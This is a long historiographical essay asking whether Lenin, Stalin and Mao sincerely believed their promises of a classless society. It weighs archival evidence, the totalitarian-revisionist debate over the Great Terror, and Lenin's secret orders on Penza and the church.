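# Whether communist leaders sincerely believed their promises of future equality

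## The promise of equality and how belief in it can be tested

A communist party ruled Russia and then the Soviet Union from 1917 to 1991, and another has ruled China since 1949. Both promised that the party would hold exceptional powers only temporarily, and that people would then live without classes, a coercive state or want. Neither country achieved this. Historians still dispute whether the leaders believed the promise, used it as a pretext for holding power, or did some of both, and whether their sincerity made any difference to the millions who died under them. They disagree partly about method, since some historians of the Soviet Union start from the rulers' ideas and others from social conditions.

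### Two phases and a dictatorship

The promise goes back to a few paragraphs in *Critique of the Gotha Program*, Karl Marx's 1875 comments on the draft platform of the German workers' party, where he sketched what would follow capitalism. In a first phase, land and factories would belong to everyone, and each worker would draw goods in proportion to his work, after deductions for such things as schools, new machinery and people who cannot work. Marx granted that the results would be unequal, since a strong worker would earn more than a weak one, and a man with children would have less per head than a bachelor on the same pay.

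Marx expected distribution by need only in a higher phase of communism. First, the division of labour must no longer enslave people, work must have become something they want for its own sake, and production must have grown until wealth flows abundantly. Then society can adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" Neither phase involves equal pay for all, so a leader who defended wage differences did not break the promise just by doing so.

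Marx placed a political transition between capitalism and communism, in which the state could only be "the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat", the class of workers who have only their labour to live on. He did not say in these notes how long the transition would last or who would decide that it was over.

Lenin, who led the Bolshevik wing of Russian Marxism, adopted the whole scheme in 1917. In *The State and Revolution*, he tied the two phases to the "withering away" of the state and followed the common practice of calling the lower phase socialism. In March 1918 his party named itself after the goal, becoming the Russian Communist Party. By the early 1920s its leaders equated the dictatorship of the proletariat with their party's rule. Other Marxists, including Karl Kautsky and Rosa Luxemburg, had already attacked this as a betrayal of Marx.

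The Chinese communists learned the scheme from the Russians. In 1949, three months before he proclaimed the People's Republic, Mao Zedong published the essay *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship*. In it he agreed that parties and the state machinery would wither away once classes had gone, but argued that the state had to grow stronger for now.

The main events run as follows.

| Year | Event |
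|---|---|
| 1917 | The tsar abdicates after the February revolution; in October the Bolsheviks take power |
| 1918 | The Bolsheviks close the elected Constituent Assembly after one session; War Communism begins, with grain seizure, nationalisation and rationing |
| 1921 | Lenin replaces War Communism with the New Economic Policy, a partial return to markets; Chinese communists found their party |
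| 1924 | Lenin dies, and Stalin defeats his rivals over the next five years |
| 1929 | Stalin begins to force peasants into collective farms; famine follows in 1932–1933 |
| 1936–1938 | Moscow stages trials of Old Bolsheviks, members from before the revolution; the Great Terror of 1937–1938 brings mass arrests and executions |
| 1949 | Mao's party takes power in China |
| 1953–1956 | Stalin dies, and three years later his successor Khrushchev denounces him |
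| 1958 | Mao launches the Great Leap Forward, which leads to famine |
| 1961 | A new Soviet party programme promises communism to the living generation |
| 1966–1976 | Mao's Cultural Revolution, which ends with his death |
| 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

### Four beliefs that can come apart

To ask whether Lenin or Mao "believed in communism" is to ask several things at once. A leader may or may not believe

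1. that the goal is good and people can reach it;
2. that the means he has chosen lead there;
3. that he and his party have a right to rule in the meantime;
4. that the reports reaching him are true.

He is sincere about any one of these if he holds the belief he professes. He is cynical if he professes it without holding it, because doing so helps him gain or keep power. (He may also have talked himself into a convenient belief by looking away from the evidence against it, a possibility that complicates everything below.)

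The Menshevik leaders of 1917 show that socialists could believe in the goal of a socialist society while rejecting the seizure of power as a means to it and claiming no right to rule on its behalf. The Mensheviks were the Bolsheviks' rivals within Russian Marxism. *The Russian Revolution* (Harding, 2008) explains that they thought Russia was not yet ready for a socialist revolution, because socialism presumes an end to scarcity and the country lacked advanced industry, and because its workers lacked the long democratic experience that would fit them to govern. With other socialists, the Mensheviks led the Petrograd soviet, the council of workers' and soldiers' deputies in the capital. Harding thinks it undeniable that the soviet's leaders could have taken power the day it was formed, and after July, crowds and soldiers pressed them to do so, but they kept refusing. Whether the Mensheviks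 on the council had accurate reports of what the crowds wanted is a separate question.

Evidence of one belief is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A letter showing that Stalin was certain of his right to rule does not show what he thought about distribution by need. A leader can also be sure of the goal while privately doubting this year's harvest figures.

### The likelihood test

A speech, a letter or an act supports sincerity only as far as it is more probable if the leader was sincere than if he was cynical. Written as a rule for odds:

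odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if sincere ÷ probability of the evidence if cynical)

Suppose a historian starts with even odds that a leader was sincere, then finds a letter of a kind that 60 in 100 sincere leaders would have written and 30 in 100 cynics. Sincere leaders are twice as likely to have written it, so the odds become 2 to 1, and the probability of sincerity rises from one half to two thirds. Suppose instead she finds an anniversary speech about the classless future. Leaders are expected to give such speeches, so perhaps 95 in 100 would give one, whether sincere or cynical. The probability then stays at one half, however many similar speeches she finds.

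The historian's starting odds also matter. A sceptic who began at 1 to 4 would reach only 2 to 4, a probability of one third, after reading the same letter. The two historians can therefore agree on the letter's strength as evidence and still disagree about whether the leader believed the promise. A second letter of equal strength would move the first historian from 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. If the leader merely copied the same phrases to another correspondent, the second letter adds almost nothing.

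Nobody can count sincere and cynical dictators, so the numbers are judgements. The exercise is useful because it makes historians work out what a cynic would have done in the same position, a step they might otherwise skip.

It also requires her to state which alternative she has in mind. For example, the Mensheviks refused power. This is what we would expect if they believed that Russia was unready, but it would be very odd if their Marxism was a front for ambition, so the refusal counts heavily against ambition. In Harding's account, however, Lenin accused them of using talk of unreadiness to hide cowardice. A coward would also have refused power, so the refusal hardly helps to distinguish conviction from fear.

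### Which kinds of evidence count for most

Conduct that harms a leader's own interests is the strongest evidence of sincere belief. A cynic who professes beliefs for personal gain has little reason to continue when they lead to prison or the loss of office. However, a leader may also accept hardship in the hope of gaining power later. And the years that many Bolsheviks spent in tsarist prisons and exile are evidence of what they believed before 1917, which they may have stopped believing by 1937.

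Another kind of evidence is what leaders do when they think no outsider will see. In 1940 Stalin and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, decided to shoot more than 20,000 captured Polish officers at Katyn. The historian J. Arch Getty points out in his introduction to the Stalin Digital Archive, Yale University Press's online edition of Stalin's papers, that they recorded the decision and their justifications in memos and resolutions. They had no public to impress, so these records are consistent with their feeling entitled to order the killings, which bears on whether they believed in their right to rule. The records are very little evidence of whether they expected a classless society. The leaders also had one another as an audience, even in secret.

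Private letters rank somewhat lower because they are written for a reader. Getty finds that Stalin was informal and often unguarded in letters to his closest Politburo assistants, which makes these letters much better evidence than his speeches. But the assistants were also his subordinates, and he might have hidden his real views from them.

Public texts are weaker evidence still, and historians disagree about how much weaker. Lars Lih, who has studied the Bolsheviks' writings for decades, separates the "external" ideology that the regime spread among the population from the "internal" ideology of its leaders. He looks for the internal ideology partly in the many speeches of Grigory Zinoviev, one of Lenin's closest associates. In *What was Bolshevism?*, a review of Lih's book of the same name, Biggart asks what evidence there is that Zinoviev's speeches expressed his own outlook and were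 not "simply curated party rhetoric". He adds that the story Lih draws from the leaders' texts is hardly distinguishable from the party's ordinary propaganda. This seems a sound objection to relying on speeches alone, since Zinoviev would have said much the same if he had believed none of it. A public text is stronger evidence when the speaker admits something that embarrasses him.

Statements made under threat are the weakest evidence of belief. A prisoner who expects to be shot and fears for his family will tend to say what his interrogator wants, whatever he believes. But if he defies the interrogator, his words are among the strongest evidence, because he puts himself at risk by saying them.

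### What historians can read

The better kinds of evidence are mostly in archives, and governments control access to them. In the Soviet period, visiting scholars declared a topic, and officials approved or refused their requests for files according to that topic. After 1991, the Communist Party's archives joined the Russian state system and opened to the public. Euromaidan Press' *Prisoners of state secrecy* recounts that historians greeted this change as an "archival revolution". The main gain for studying leaders' beliefs was Stalin's personal archive. Major portions of it are now open, including drafts of his speeches and his correspondence with his lieutenants.

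Scholars never got access to the Presidential Archive, the central archive of the KGB (the Soviet security police) or the Foreign Intelligence Service's archive, according to the Wilson Center's *The Final Years of the USSR*. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered agencies to declassify every file on political repression. But the historian Nikita Petrov complains in The Moscow Times' *Why More Russian Archives Are Likely to Close* that the FSB, the KGB's successor, froze declassification in its own archive on the pretext of protecting sources and methods.

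Russia was already restricting access to its archives before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bryson (2025), in *Russian History without Russia*, notes that in 2016 the government rejected petitions to open the KGB's records, which are to stay secret until 2044, and put Rosarkhiv, the federal archive agency, under the president's administration. In 2019, at least two Moscow courts backed the FSB's refusal to name the members of the three-man panels that passed death sentences without trial, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Authorities Seal Stalin-Era NKVD Archives* (2019). By conservative estimates, as many as 700,000 people were executed in the Great Terror.

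On 20 March 2025, a Rosarkhiv order restricted access to files that had been open. Russian law gives anyone access to a Stalin-era case 75 years after it closed, but archives began showing these files only to relatives who could prove the connection. In a letter quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *In the dark* (2025), the president's office said about 4.5 million open files contained "sensitive information". Foreigners also need special permission in advance. *Russian Archive Diaries*, the blog of SRAS, a firm that does archive research for clients, reported in January 2026 that the main State Archive was working as usual for Russian citizens. It also reported that RGASPI, which holds the older party records and Stalin's papers, had closed the personal files of prominent Communists. The historian Aaron Retish says in Times Higher Education's *Locked out of archives, scholars forced to study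 Russia from afar* (2025) that most Western scholars have "almost no access" to documents inside Russia.

This harms the study of Stalin's beliefs less than one might fear, because scholars published and translated many documents while the archives were open. Ukrainian law has also required openness about Soviet records since 2015, and the country's secret police files give Bryson's colleagues a "back door" into the rest of the Union. The harm is greater for research on new questions and for anyone who wants to check an old quotation against the file.

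China had no equivalent of the Soviet collapse in 1991, but its archives began to open cautiously in the early 1980s. A 1987 law generally allowed access to files after 30 years, except those touching the state's "security or vital interests". Provincial, county and city archives began to show files from after 1949 in the 1990s, but Ghosh and Urbansky (2017), in *China from Without*, report that the Central Archives stayed closed to virtually all researchers. The provincial archive of Shaanxi released 58,497 volumes, some of them on the Cultural Revolution, according to a state news report carried in China Digital Times' *Shannxi opens archives about Cultural Revolution*.

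Historians of Mao have therefore often had to study the central leadership from the provinces, using what Beijing sent down and what local officials sent up. These sources are useful for judging what Mao was told, but much less so for judging what he thought, and the local reports are themselves slanted. Kraus (2016), who worked in 25 Chinese archives, found in *Researching the History of the People's Republic of China* that many reports followed the same formula, listing work completed, then achievements and shortcomings, then proposals for what to do next.

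Chinese archives began closing to researchers around the time Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012. The Foreign Ministry's archive, which had made some 80,000 folders available, shut, and when it reopened in 2013 only about 8,000 remained, by some estimates, many of them full of congratulatory telegrams. Local archives also withdrew files, often while digitising them, and a deputy director in Shanghai told Kraus that a file open today might not be open in a year. VOA's *Historians say increased censorship in China makes research hard* reports that by 2024 historians were describing restrictions at the vast majority of local archives, heavy redaction of digitised files, and a crackdown on the flea markets where they used to buy discarded papers. Access still varies from city to city. Goh (2026), in *When it comes to archival research, nationality and nation-state matter*, writes that archivists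 in Xiamen turned him away in late 2025 because he was not a Chinese citizen, even though he had a letter of introduction, but that he got into an archive in Shanghai that December without one.

The likelihood test also applies to what a ruling party chooses to publish. In October 2026 the Central Archives released more than 5,000 items on the Long March, the communist army's retreat of 1934–1936, and Global Times' *China's Central Archives opens over 5,000 Long March items* (2026) presented them as a display of the party's revolutionary spirit. Party archivists would pick such papers whether the commanders had been believers or careerists, so the fervour in them barely changes the odds that the commanders were sincere. Papers the party did not select are stronger evidence. Li Rui, who became Mao's secretary in 1958 and later spent eight years in prison, kept diaries from 1938 to 2019. In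 March 2026 a federal court in California ruled that they could stay at Stanford University, where the Hoover Institution (2026) keeps them open to researchers. Witnesses on both sides of the case had testified that in China the collection would at least be censored.

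## How historians of the Soviet Union split over intentions and circumstances

Until the party's archives opened after 1991, historians debated Soviet leaders' motives with access to very few of the leaders' own papers. By then, Western historians had divided into two camps. The totalitarian school, dominant in the early Cold War, explained Soviet history mainly by what the rulers believed and intended. From the 1970s, a revisionist school looked for causes in social pressures, rival institutions and emergencies.

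### Rulers or society

Robert Conquest, Richard Pipes and Martin Malia, the best-known historians of the totalitarian school, traced Stalin's dictatorship to Marxist ideology and to the way Lenin had built and run his party. The school took its name from a political science model in which one party with one official ideology controls everything, usually under a single leader. Davies and Harris point out in *Joseph Stalin* that those who used the model treated the leader as a function of the system and did hardly any empirical work on what Lenin or Stalin in particular thought. Robert Tucker broke with this approach in his biography of Stalin, arguing that Stalinism was far from inevitable and owed a great deal to Stalin's own drive for power.

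The revisionists mostly began with people below the leadership. Alexander Rabinowitch reconstructed the events of 1917 in Petrograd and found a popular movement where older accounts had described a coup by conspirators. Moshe Lewin studied how the state took grain from the peasants, and saw leaders reacting to one shortage after another. Sheila Fitzpatrick studied the workers whom the regime promoted into better jobs and who had their own reasons to support it. Stephen Cohen wrote a biography of Nikolai Bukharin, whom Stalin defeated in the late 1920s, to show that Bolshevism could have led to a milder system.

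The revisionists had a strong case on 1917. The Marxist historian Murphy notes in a 2006 lecture, *Can we write the history of the Russian Revolution?*, that 507 of the 670 delegates who arrived at the national congress of soviets in October 1917 favoured handing power to the soviets. This is evidence against the view that a handful of plotters acted alone. It is much weaker evidence about Lenin's intentions, since a delegate could want soviet power without foreseeing that one party would keep it.

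The two camps also relied on different sources. Conquest worked largely from the memoirs of survivors and defectors, and from information Khrushchev's government released after 1956. Getty, the revisionist who wrote most about the terror, relied heavily on the party archive of Smolensk province, which the German army captured in 1941 and which later came into American hands. Survivors of interrogation had seen the state at its most purposeful, while the Smolensk files are full of local officials who ignored instructions and kept bad records. This difference helps explain why Conquest saw the state as tightly controlled and Getty saw it as disorganized. Neither historian had a record of Stalin's own reasoning.

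Cold War politics influenced both interpretations. The Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency, helped to set up the main centres of Russian studies, where, by Murphy's account, scholars applied a model of tyranny that had been used against Hitler to the Soviet Union, a former ally. The critique *Western historians* makes the opposite charge, that younger scholars, disillusioned with American democracy, took Washington's hostility to the Soviet Union as a sign that the country could not be so bad. Either account may be true of particular scholars, but neither is evidence of who ordered what in 1937.

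### Where sincerity comes in

Historians grouped in the same camp disagreed about whether Soviet leaders meant what they said, though the split between the schools is easily mistaken for a split over that question. Malia, in *The Soviet Tragedy* (1994), blamed the ideal itself. He argued that the Bolsheviks sincerely set out to abolish private property and the market, and that they became more coercive the more faithfully they pursued this goal, because only force could achieve it. Pipes, in his history of the revolution, gave far more weight to the hunger for power. Conquest likewise portrayed Stalin as killing mainly to make his own rule absolute.

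The revisionists often took no position on whether Soviet leaders believed their promises of equality. A historian who explains forced grain collection by a shortfall in the cities can finish her account without asking whether Stalin expected a classless society. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but it leaves the question of belief open. Getty's early work shows Stalin reacting to one crisis after another, which is consistent with his being either a devout Marxist or an adventurer.

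### The Great Terror as a test

Conquest's *The Great Terror* (1968) describes a campaign that Stalin planned from above. In Conquest's account, Stalin arranged the murder of the Leningrad party chief Sergei Kirov in December 1934, used it as a pretext against his old rivals, and widened the killing step by step. Getty's *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) rejects the idea of a single plan. According to Davies and Harris's summary, Getty saw a chaotic system in which institutions often escaped Moscow's control and Stalin largely improvised. Getty traced much of the violence to a long conflict between the centre and provincial party bosses.

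If Conquest was right, the archives should contain orders from Stalin that predate the mass arrests. They should instead show provincial officials acting ahead of Moscow if Getty was right.

Historians found Order 00447, in which the NKVD, the Soviet political police, set how many people each region would shoot or imprison. On 2 July 1937 Stalin sent regional party and police chiefs a Politburo decision about criminals and former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich) who had returned from deportation. According to a history published by the Hoover Institution, the chiefs had five days to report how many of these people they would shoot, how many they would send to camps or prisons, and who would sit on the three-man sentencing panels, or troikas. Moscow revised the figures, and Nikolai Yezhov, head of the NKVD, then issued them in the order, which the Politburo approved on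 31 July.

Each region received one quota for executions and another for imprisonment. The Moscow region had to shoot 5,000 people and imprison 30,000, according to the extract in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions*. The national plan was to execute 75,950 people and imprison 193,000 in four months. Gregory calculates in *Lenins Brain* that this meant 883 executions every working day. Former kulaks were the main target, along with veterans of the White armies, members of rival socialist parties and ordinary criminals. The NKVD ran parallel operations against Soviet Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities.

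The operation lasted until November 1938. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* reports that by then the troikas had sentenced 767,000 people under this order, and the police had shot 387,000 of them, about five times the original plan. For the terror as a whole, Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, gives 1.7 million arrests from October 1936 to November 1938, and 740,000 death sentences. He adds that these figures are about 8.5 per cent higher than the official ones, which puts the official count of death sentences at roughly 680,000.

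Stalin and his closest colleagues also approved lists of named people, many of them senior officials, whose sentences the police had decided before any trial. Khrushchev told the party congress of 1956 that Yezhov had sent Stalin 383 such lists. The lists are even harder than the quotas to reconcile with the view that Stalin had lost control, because he knew some of the people on them.

The best evidence for Getty's side is that regional officials kept asking for higher quotas, and their requests explain much of the fivefold increase. Men who were only obeying orders could have met their target and stopped. But the regional officials needed Moscow's consent for every increase, and Moscow could refuse. On 31 January 1938, the Politburo let the troikas continue in some regions and told those everywhere else to finish by 15 February, within their quotas (Bukovsky Archive, *31 january 1938 pb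 5748*, 2017).

Getty went further in chapters published in 2013. He argued that Stalin had planned contested elections under the new constitution of 1936, and that provincial party secretaries, afraid of losing them, pushed him into the mass operations. Khlevniuk replies that no document shows Stalin intending any real contest, and that Getty never explains how the operations would have saved the secretaries. He also doubts that they could have pushed Stalin into anything. Of 58 regional and republican first secretaries, 24 had lost their posts by July 1937, 11 more lost theirs that month, and almost all had gone by the end of the year. Getty's own example, Anton Vainov of Yaroslavl, was one of them. Stalin criticised him fairly mildly in March, he had lost nearly all his duties by May, and in June the police arrested him and soon afterwards shot him. Officials in this position had an obvious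 motive for asking to shoot more people, because it would show that they were not soft on enemies.

Getty's one piece of direct evidence comes from Western Siberia, where the Politburo authorised executions on 28 June 1937, several days before it wrote to the other regions. He attributes this to pressure from the local party leader, Robert Eikhe. Khlevniuk traces the documents further back. On 2 June, Yezhov's deputy had instructed the regional police chief to pursue an underground network there, adding that Yezhov attached great importance to the matter. The police chief sent in fabricated material, Yezhov passed it to Stalin, and Eikhe made the formal request last. The regional request had therefore started in Moscow. Khlevniuk concedes that nobody knows how much Eikhe contributed, so Getty could still be partly right.

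Other revisionists gave ordinary people a larger part in the terror, through meetings and denunciations. The police files give this view little support. Researchers who went through cases in Tomsk found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of them. The NKVD had its own card indexes of suspects and got more names through torture than it could use. Khlevniuk takes a side in this dispute (he calls the remaining revisionists a "historiographic sect"), but his documents seem to me to settle who launched the mass operations.

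Conquest's central claim, that Stalin started the terror and was able to stop it, survived. His picture of its victims needed correcting, because the party elite, who fill the older accounts, were a small fraction of the dead. The revisionists' most durable claim is that Stalin's control was uneven. Getty found that during Stalin's long holidays in the mid-1930s, the Politburo took 89 per cent of its decisions without him, though he agrees that Stalin dominated wherever he took an interest. Robert Thurston's claim that there was no extensive fear in the country in the late 1930s has fared badly. *Soviet History During the Great Terror* objects that he relied on mass meetings staged by party officials, who had drafted the resolutions beforehand. Such meetings are weak evidence, because terrified people would have attended and voted the same way.

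Evidence that Stalin gave the orders does not show what he believed when he gave them. Khlevniuk thinks he feared a "fifth column", people who would rise up behind the lines when war came. The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, and Germany and Japan signed a pact against international communism that November. On 2 June 1937 Stalin told a military council that the army commanders he had arrested "wanted to make a second Spain in the USSR". Stephen Kotkin, in the second volume of his biography of Stalin, thinks no crisis forced Stalin to act, and suggests that he wanted to break the will of his closest associates. In *Just like that*, her review of the book, Fitzpatrick (2018) finds this implausible, since most of those associates survived and at least two did not seem broken. She thinks nobody really has a good explanation.

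Kotkin and Khlevniuk disagree less than they seem to, because Kotkin describes the danger that existed and Khlevniuk the danger that Stalin perceived. If both are right, Stalin was sincere but badly wrong about the facts, partly because his own police were inventing evidence to please him. He cannot have believed that every victim was guilty, since he set quotas for executions in each region before any panel had looked at the cases. But he could still have believed that the groups he targeted contained many people who would help an invader, and that stopping them justified killing the innocent people among them.

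### Ideology as something people used

During the 1990s the debate moved away from choosing between ideas and circumstances. Kotkin's earlier book *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), about the steel town of Magnitogorsk, describes residents learning to "speak Bolshevik". They used the official language to get housing or defend themselves at work, whether or not they believed all of it, and in time it shaped how they understood their own lives. Michael David-Fox has since argued that "ideology" covers several things, including doctrine, worldview, performance and faith. A person may have some of these without the others.

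David Priestland applies a similar approach to Stalin. As Davies and Harris report, he distinguishes a Marxism in which economic forces and technique drive history from a more romantic one that relies on heroism and will. Stalin moved between the two but leaned towards the romantic one. After the arrests of 1937, Stalin blamed the corruption of officials on too much attention to technique and too little to politics. This interpretation gives ideas a role in the terror without treating them as a plan for it. A leader who believes that willpower can overcome material obstacles will be inclined to blame a failing factory on people with the wrong will.

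The historian Ronald Suny, in Meduza's *‘Bolshevik politics was warfare’* (2023), calls Stalin a pragmatic manipulator who identified himself with the revolutionary cause, so that promoting the revolution and promoting himself went together. If that is right, much of the usual evidence for cynicism is weaker, because a man who thinks the revolution depends on him will scheme for office just as hard as one who only wants the office. Davies and Harris, drawing on Stalin's private correspondence, conclude that Stalin was "genuinely driven by ideology, but flexible in his tactics".

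The participants disagree about what the dispute achieved. In *Revisionism in soviet history*, Fitzpatrick argues that Cold War passions hid a simpler dispute between academic disciplines, in which social historians challenged the dominance of political history. She credits the revisionists with appreciating contingency and setting new professional standards, especially in the use of archives. Baltic Worlds' *A leading lady in Soviet studies* (2012) describes her once controversial view of Soviet society as commonplace in the field. Murphy admires the historians of 1917, but thinks some of those who went on to study the Stalin years made absurd claims about popular support. He also thinks that since 1991 the profession has drifted back towards the old account in which Lenin led directly to the camps. The general public may never have abandoned that account. Active History's *Bridging the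 Gap* (2025) cites Fitzpatrick's judgement that the revisionists did little to change how people outside universities see the Soviet Union.

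## Lenin's democratic promises and his conduct in power

Between April and October 1917, Lenin promised Russians a state that ordinary workers would run. By the end of 1921, his party had outlawed all other parties and barred its own members from organising against their leaders, and its political police could shoot people without trial. Historians accept this contrast but disagree about whether Lenin meant the promises when he made them.

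### What he promised

Lenin returned from exile in Switzerland in April 1917, a few weeks after the tsar fell, and presented his programme in the April Theses. The text, reprinted in *On Participation* (2022), calls for a republic of soviets throughout the country and the abolition of the police, the army and the bureaucracy. All officials would be elected, subject to recall at any time, and paid no more than the average wage of a competent worker.

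He gave the reasoning in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote that August and September while hiding from arrest. Workers would need a state only to hold down their former masters, and such a state "begins to wither away immediately". Lenin thought running the economy would consist mainly of accounting and control, which capitalism had made so simple that any literate person could do it. Holding down the old owners would also be easy, because a majority would be suppressing a minority. The armed people could do it with almost no special machinery, and with far less bloodshed than earlier rulers had needed against slaves and workers.

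Lenin was more careful about the classless society itself. He wrote that there was no material for judging how long the withering away of the state would take, and that no socialist had ever "promised" that the higher phase of communism would arrive. Because he presented distribution by need as a forecast, he cannot be accused of breaking a promise about it. He could, however, break his commitments on officials, their pay, and the police and army, which were due immediately.

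*The State and Revolution* barely discusses the party's role or what would happen if the workers elected its opponents, so it gave readers very little warning of one-party rule. Lenin was more open about force, and expected the armed workers to punish cheats swiftly and severely, since they were "practical men and not sentimental intellectuals".

There is good evidence that Lenin took the theory seriously. *The State and Revolution* was published only in 1918, too late to help him gain power. In July 1917, while the police were looking for him, he sent a private note asking his colleague Lev Kamenev to publish his notebook on Marxism and the state if the authorities killed him. He probably would not have worried about the notebook then if he had used theory only to win support, though an author's vanity may explain some of his concern.

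Lenin's pledge to convene the Constituent Assembly, an elected body that was to write Russia's constitution, is much weaker evidence of sincerity. The Bolsheviks had attacked the Provisional Government for putting off the elections, and on taking power they promised to convene the Assembly on time. The promise was popular, so a politician who didn't mean it would have made it as readily as one who did. Trotsky recalled in 1924 that Lenin had wanted to postpone the elections right after the October revolution, but his colleagues had overruled him.

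### What became of the promises

The elections to the Constituent Assembly went ahead in November 1917. The Bolsheviks led in Petrograd and Moscow but won only about a quarter of the national vote. The Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), a socialist party supported mainly by peasants, won about two-fifths and had a majority when the Assembly met on 5 January 1918, by the calendar Russia then used. The Assembly refused to endorse soviet rule, and the government dissolved it after one session.

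*Lenin and the Making of the Soviet State* (Brooks and Chernyavskiy, 2007) prints part of Lenin's draft decree. In it he argued that only class institutions such as the soviets could break the resistance of the propertied, so yielding to a parliament would be a step backwards. He also complained that voters had chosen from outdated lists, because the SRs had since split and their left wing now supported him.

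Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German Marxist, answered the second argument from a German prison later in 1918. She wrote that if the Assembly was out of date, the Bolsheviks should have held new elections without delay. They never did. A leader who believed that the lists had cheated him would have expected to do better with correct ones, so this complaint looks like a pretext. The first argument may well have been sincere, since Lenin had been calling for a republic of soviets instead of a parliamentary republic since April 1917.

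If Lenin believed that the soviets were a higher form of democracy, he should have accepted the results of elections to them. In the spring of 1918 the Mensheviks and SRs won elections to soviets in some provincial towns. Local Bolsheviks disbanded several of these soviets, and in June the central soviet executive expelled both parties. This counts against him more than closing the Constituent Assembly does, because he had said that the soviets should decide.

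Other restrictions had started earlier. The new authorities closed several newspapers on 26 October 1917, the day after the seizure of power began. On 28 November Lenin signed a decree outlawing the liberal Constitutional Democrats as a party of "enemies of the people". On 7 December the government set up the Cheka, a political police with the right to shoot people without trial, take hostages and run forced-labour camps. The Left SRs, who had briefly shared power, lost their place after one of them killed the German ambassador in July 1918. Brooks and Chernyavskiy report that every party but the Bolsheviks was illegal by 1921. That March the party congress also banned factions, which made it nearly impossible for members who opposed Lenin to organise before the next congress.

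The promise about pay lapsed within months. In April 1918 Lenin publicly admitted that high salaries for engineers and other experts were a retreat from the principles of the Paris Commune, the workers' government of 1871 that he had taken as his model. He could have presented the salaries as a technical matter, and he was more likely to make such an embarrassing admission if the principle mattered to him.

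### The secret orders

Soviet editors left more than 3,500 known documents out of Lenin's *Complete Collected Works*. After the archives opened, Richard Pipes published a selection as *The Unknown Lenin* (1996). Two of the suppressed documents have dominated debate about Lenin's character since.

The first concerns Penza, a province south-east of Moscow where peasants in five districts had risen against the government in August 1918, while it was seizing grain to feed the towns. In his *Telegram to Comrades Kuraev, Bosh, Minkin, and other Penza communists* (1918), dated 11 August, Lenin ordered them to hang at least 100 "notorious kulaks" in public, "so that the people see". He also told them to publish the names, take all the grain, choose hostages and, in a postscript, "find tougher people".

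The order proves that Lenin wanted people killed as an example to others, and that he fixed the number before anyone had examined any cases. It came nearly three weeks before the attempt on his own life, so he was not lashing out in reaction to it. The Petrograd police chief was murdered on the same day as that attempt, and Time describes how calls for an extreme response grew after the two attacks. The order does not prove that 100 people died. On 19 August Lenin telegraphed Penza again, "extremely indignant" that he had heard nothing definite about serious measures against the kulaks.

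The order is weak evidence that Lenin believed his promises. He justified the hangings by the interest of "the entire revolution" and a final battle with the kulaks, the same language he used in public. A believer is a little more likely than a cynic to have written this. But Lenin needed to stir up the party officials he was writing to, and a cynic could have used the same language to do that.

The second document is a letter of 19 March 1922 to the Politburo, sent through Vyacheslav Molotov, then a party secretary. It was less of a revelation than the first because two émigré periodicals had printed it in 1970–71, according to the introduction to an English translation, *Lenin Attacks the Church*. When it was written, millions were starving along the Volga. Tikhon (1922), patriarch of the Orthodox Church, recalled in *Epistle to the Faithful* that the church had begun relief work the previous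 August. He had encouraged parishes to give up unconsecrated valuables. On 23 February the government demanded the consecrated ones too, and on 15 March four people died in the town of Shuya when officials came to collect them.

Lenin told the Politburo that the famine was a unique opportunity. He expected that, with people eating human flesh and corpses lying on the roads, most peasants would either support the confiscations or at least be unable to help the clergy. He wanted several dozen arrests in Shuya and a quick trial "for opposing aid to the starving" that would end with as many influential opponents as possible being shot. An envoy and the judges would receive their instructions orally. Lenin also wanted an earlier telegram suspending the confiscations to remain in force, so that the clergy would think the government was wavering. The next day the Politburo ordered secret commissions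 to run the campaign, as Kamenev (1922) recorded in the protocol published as *Politburo Plans the Campaign*.

The letter is strong evidence of cynicism, but only about the public reason for the campaign. Lenin expected the campaign to raise hundreds of millions of gold roubles, which he said the state needed for government work, economic construction and its position at the coming international conference in Genoa. He did not mention buying food. But in a private *Letter to Vyacheslav Molotov, December 21, 1921*, he had urged his colleagues not to miss an American offer of grain, which could go to the starving and to the spring sowing. He seems to have wanted the hungry to be fed while also being willing to exploit their hunger.

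On other points the letter suggests that Lenin was sincere. He told a handful of close colleagues, whom he forbade to copy the letter, that the clergy were plainly carrying out a plan "to destroy us decisively". He was not writing for the public, so he probably believed this, but his evidence was thin, consisting of press reports, a rumour from Petrograd and Tikhon's appeal. The letter does not mention a classless society. Both a believer in communism and a man who cared only for power would have wanted to break the church, so the letter is little help in deciding which he was.

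According to Naughton (2026), in *Lenin on Liberty*, Lars Lih complains that the newly opened documents came mostly from the civil war, and that scholars took them out of context because they spoiled the official image of a humane Lenin. This is a fair warning against giving these documents too much weight, but the Soviet editors had themselves published much similar material. In 1931 they printed a telegram that Lenin had sent to Penza the day before the hanging order, which demanded "the greatest energy, speed and ruthlessness". Their later editions include his June 1918 protest to Grigory Zinoviev, whose Petrograd organisation had restrained workers from answering a political murder with mass terror.

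### Rival portraits

Pipes saw in these documents a man who despised human beings and treated them as expendable. Dmitri Volkogonov, a Soviet general who had worked in military propaganda before he gained access to the closed archives, reached a similar verdict in his 1994 biography. Their portrait fits Penza and Shuya very well, but it fits less well with the note to Kamenev or the many years Lenin gave to a cause with poor prospects. In January 1917 he told an audience of young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. People who want only power do not usually devote themselves to a revolution they may not live to see. Contempt for people can also coexist with belief in a cause, since a man may care a great deal about humanity's future while caring nothing for the peasants in front of him.

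Robert Service's 2000 biography presents Lenin as a genuine believer with an authoritarian temperament, who wanted a world without exploitation and never doubted that he knew how to achieve it. Brooks and Chernyavskiy take a similar view, suggesting that personal power and the power to transform the world were probably inseparable for him. This portrait fits all the facts, but partly because it is flexible enough to attribute any mildness to his ideals and any harshness to his temperament.

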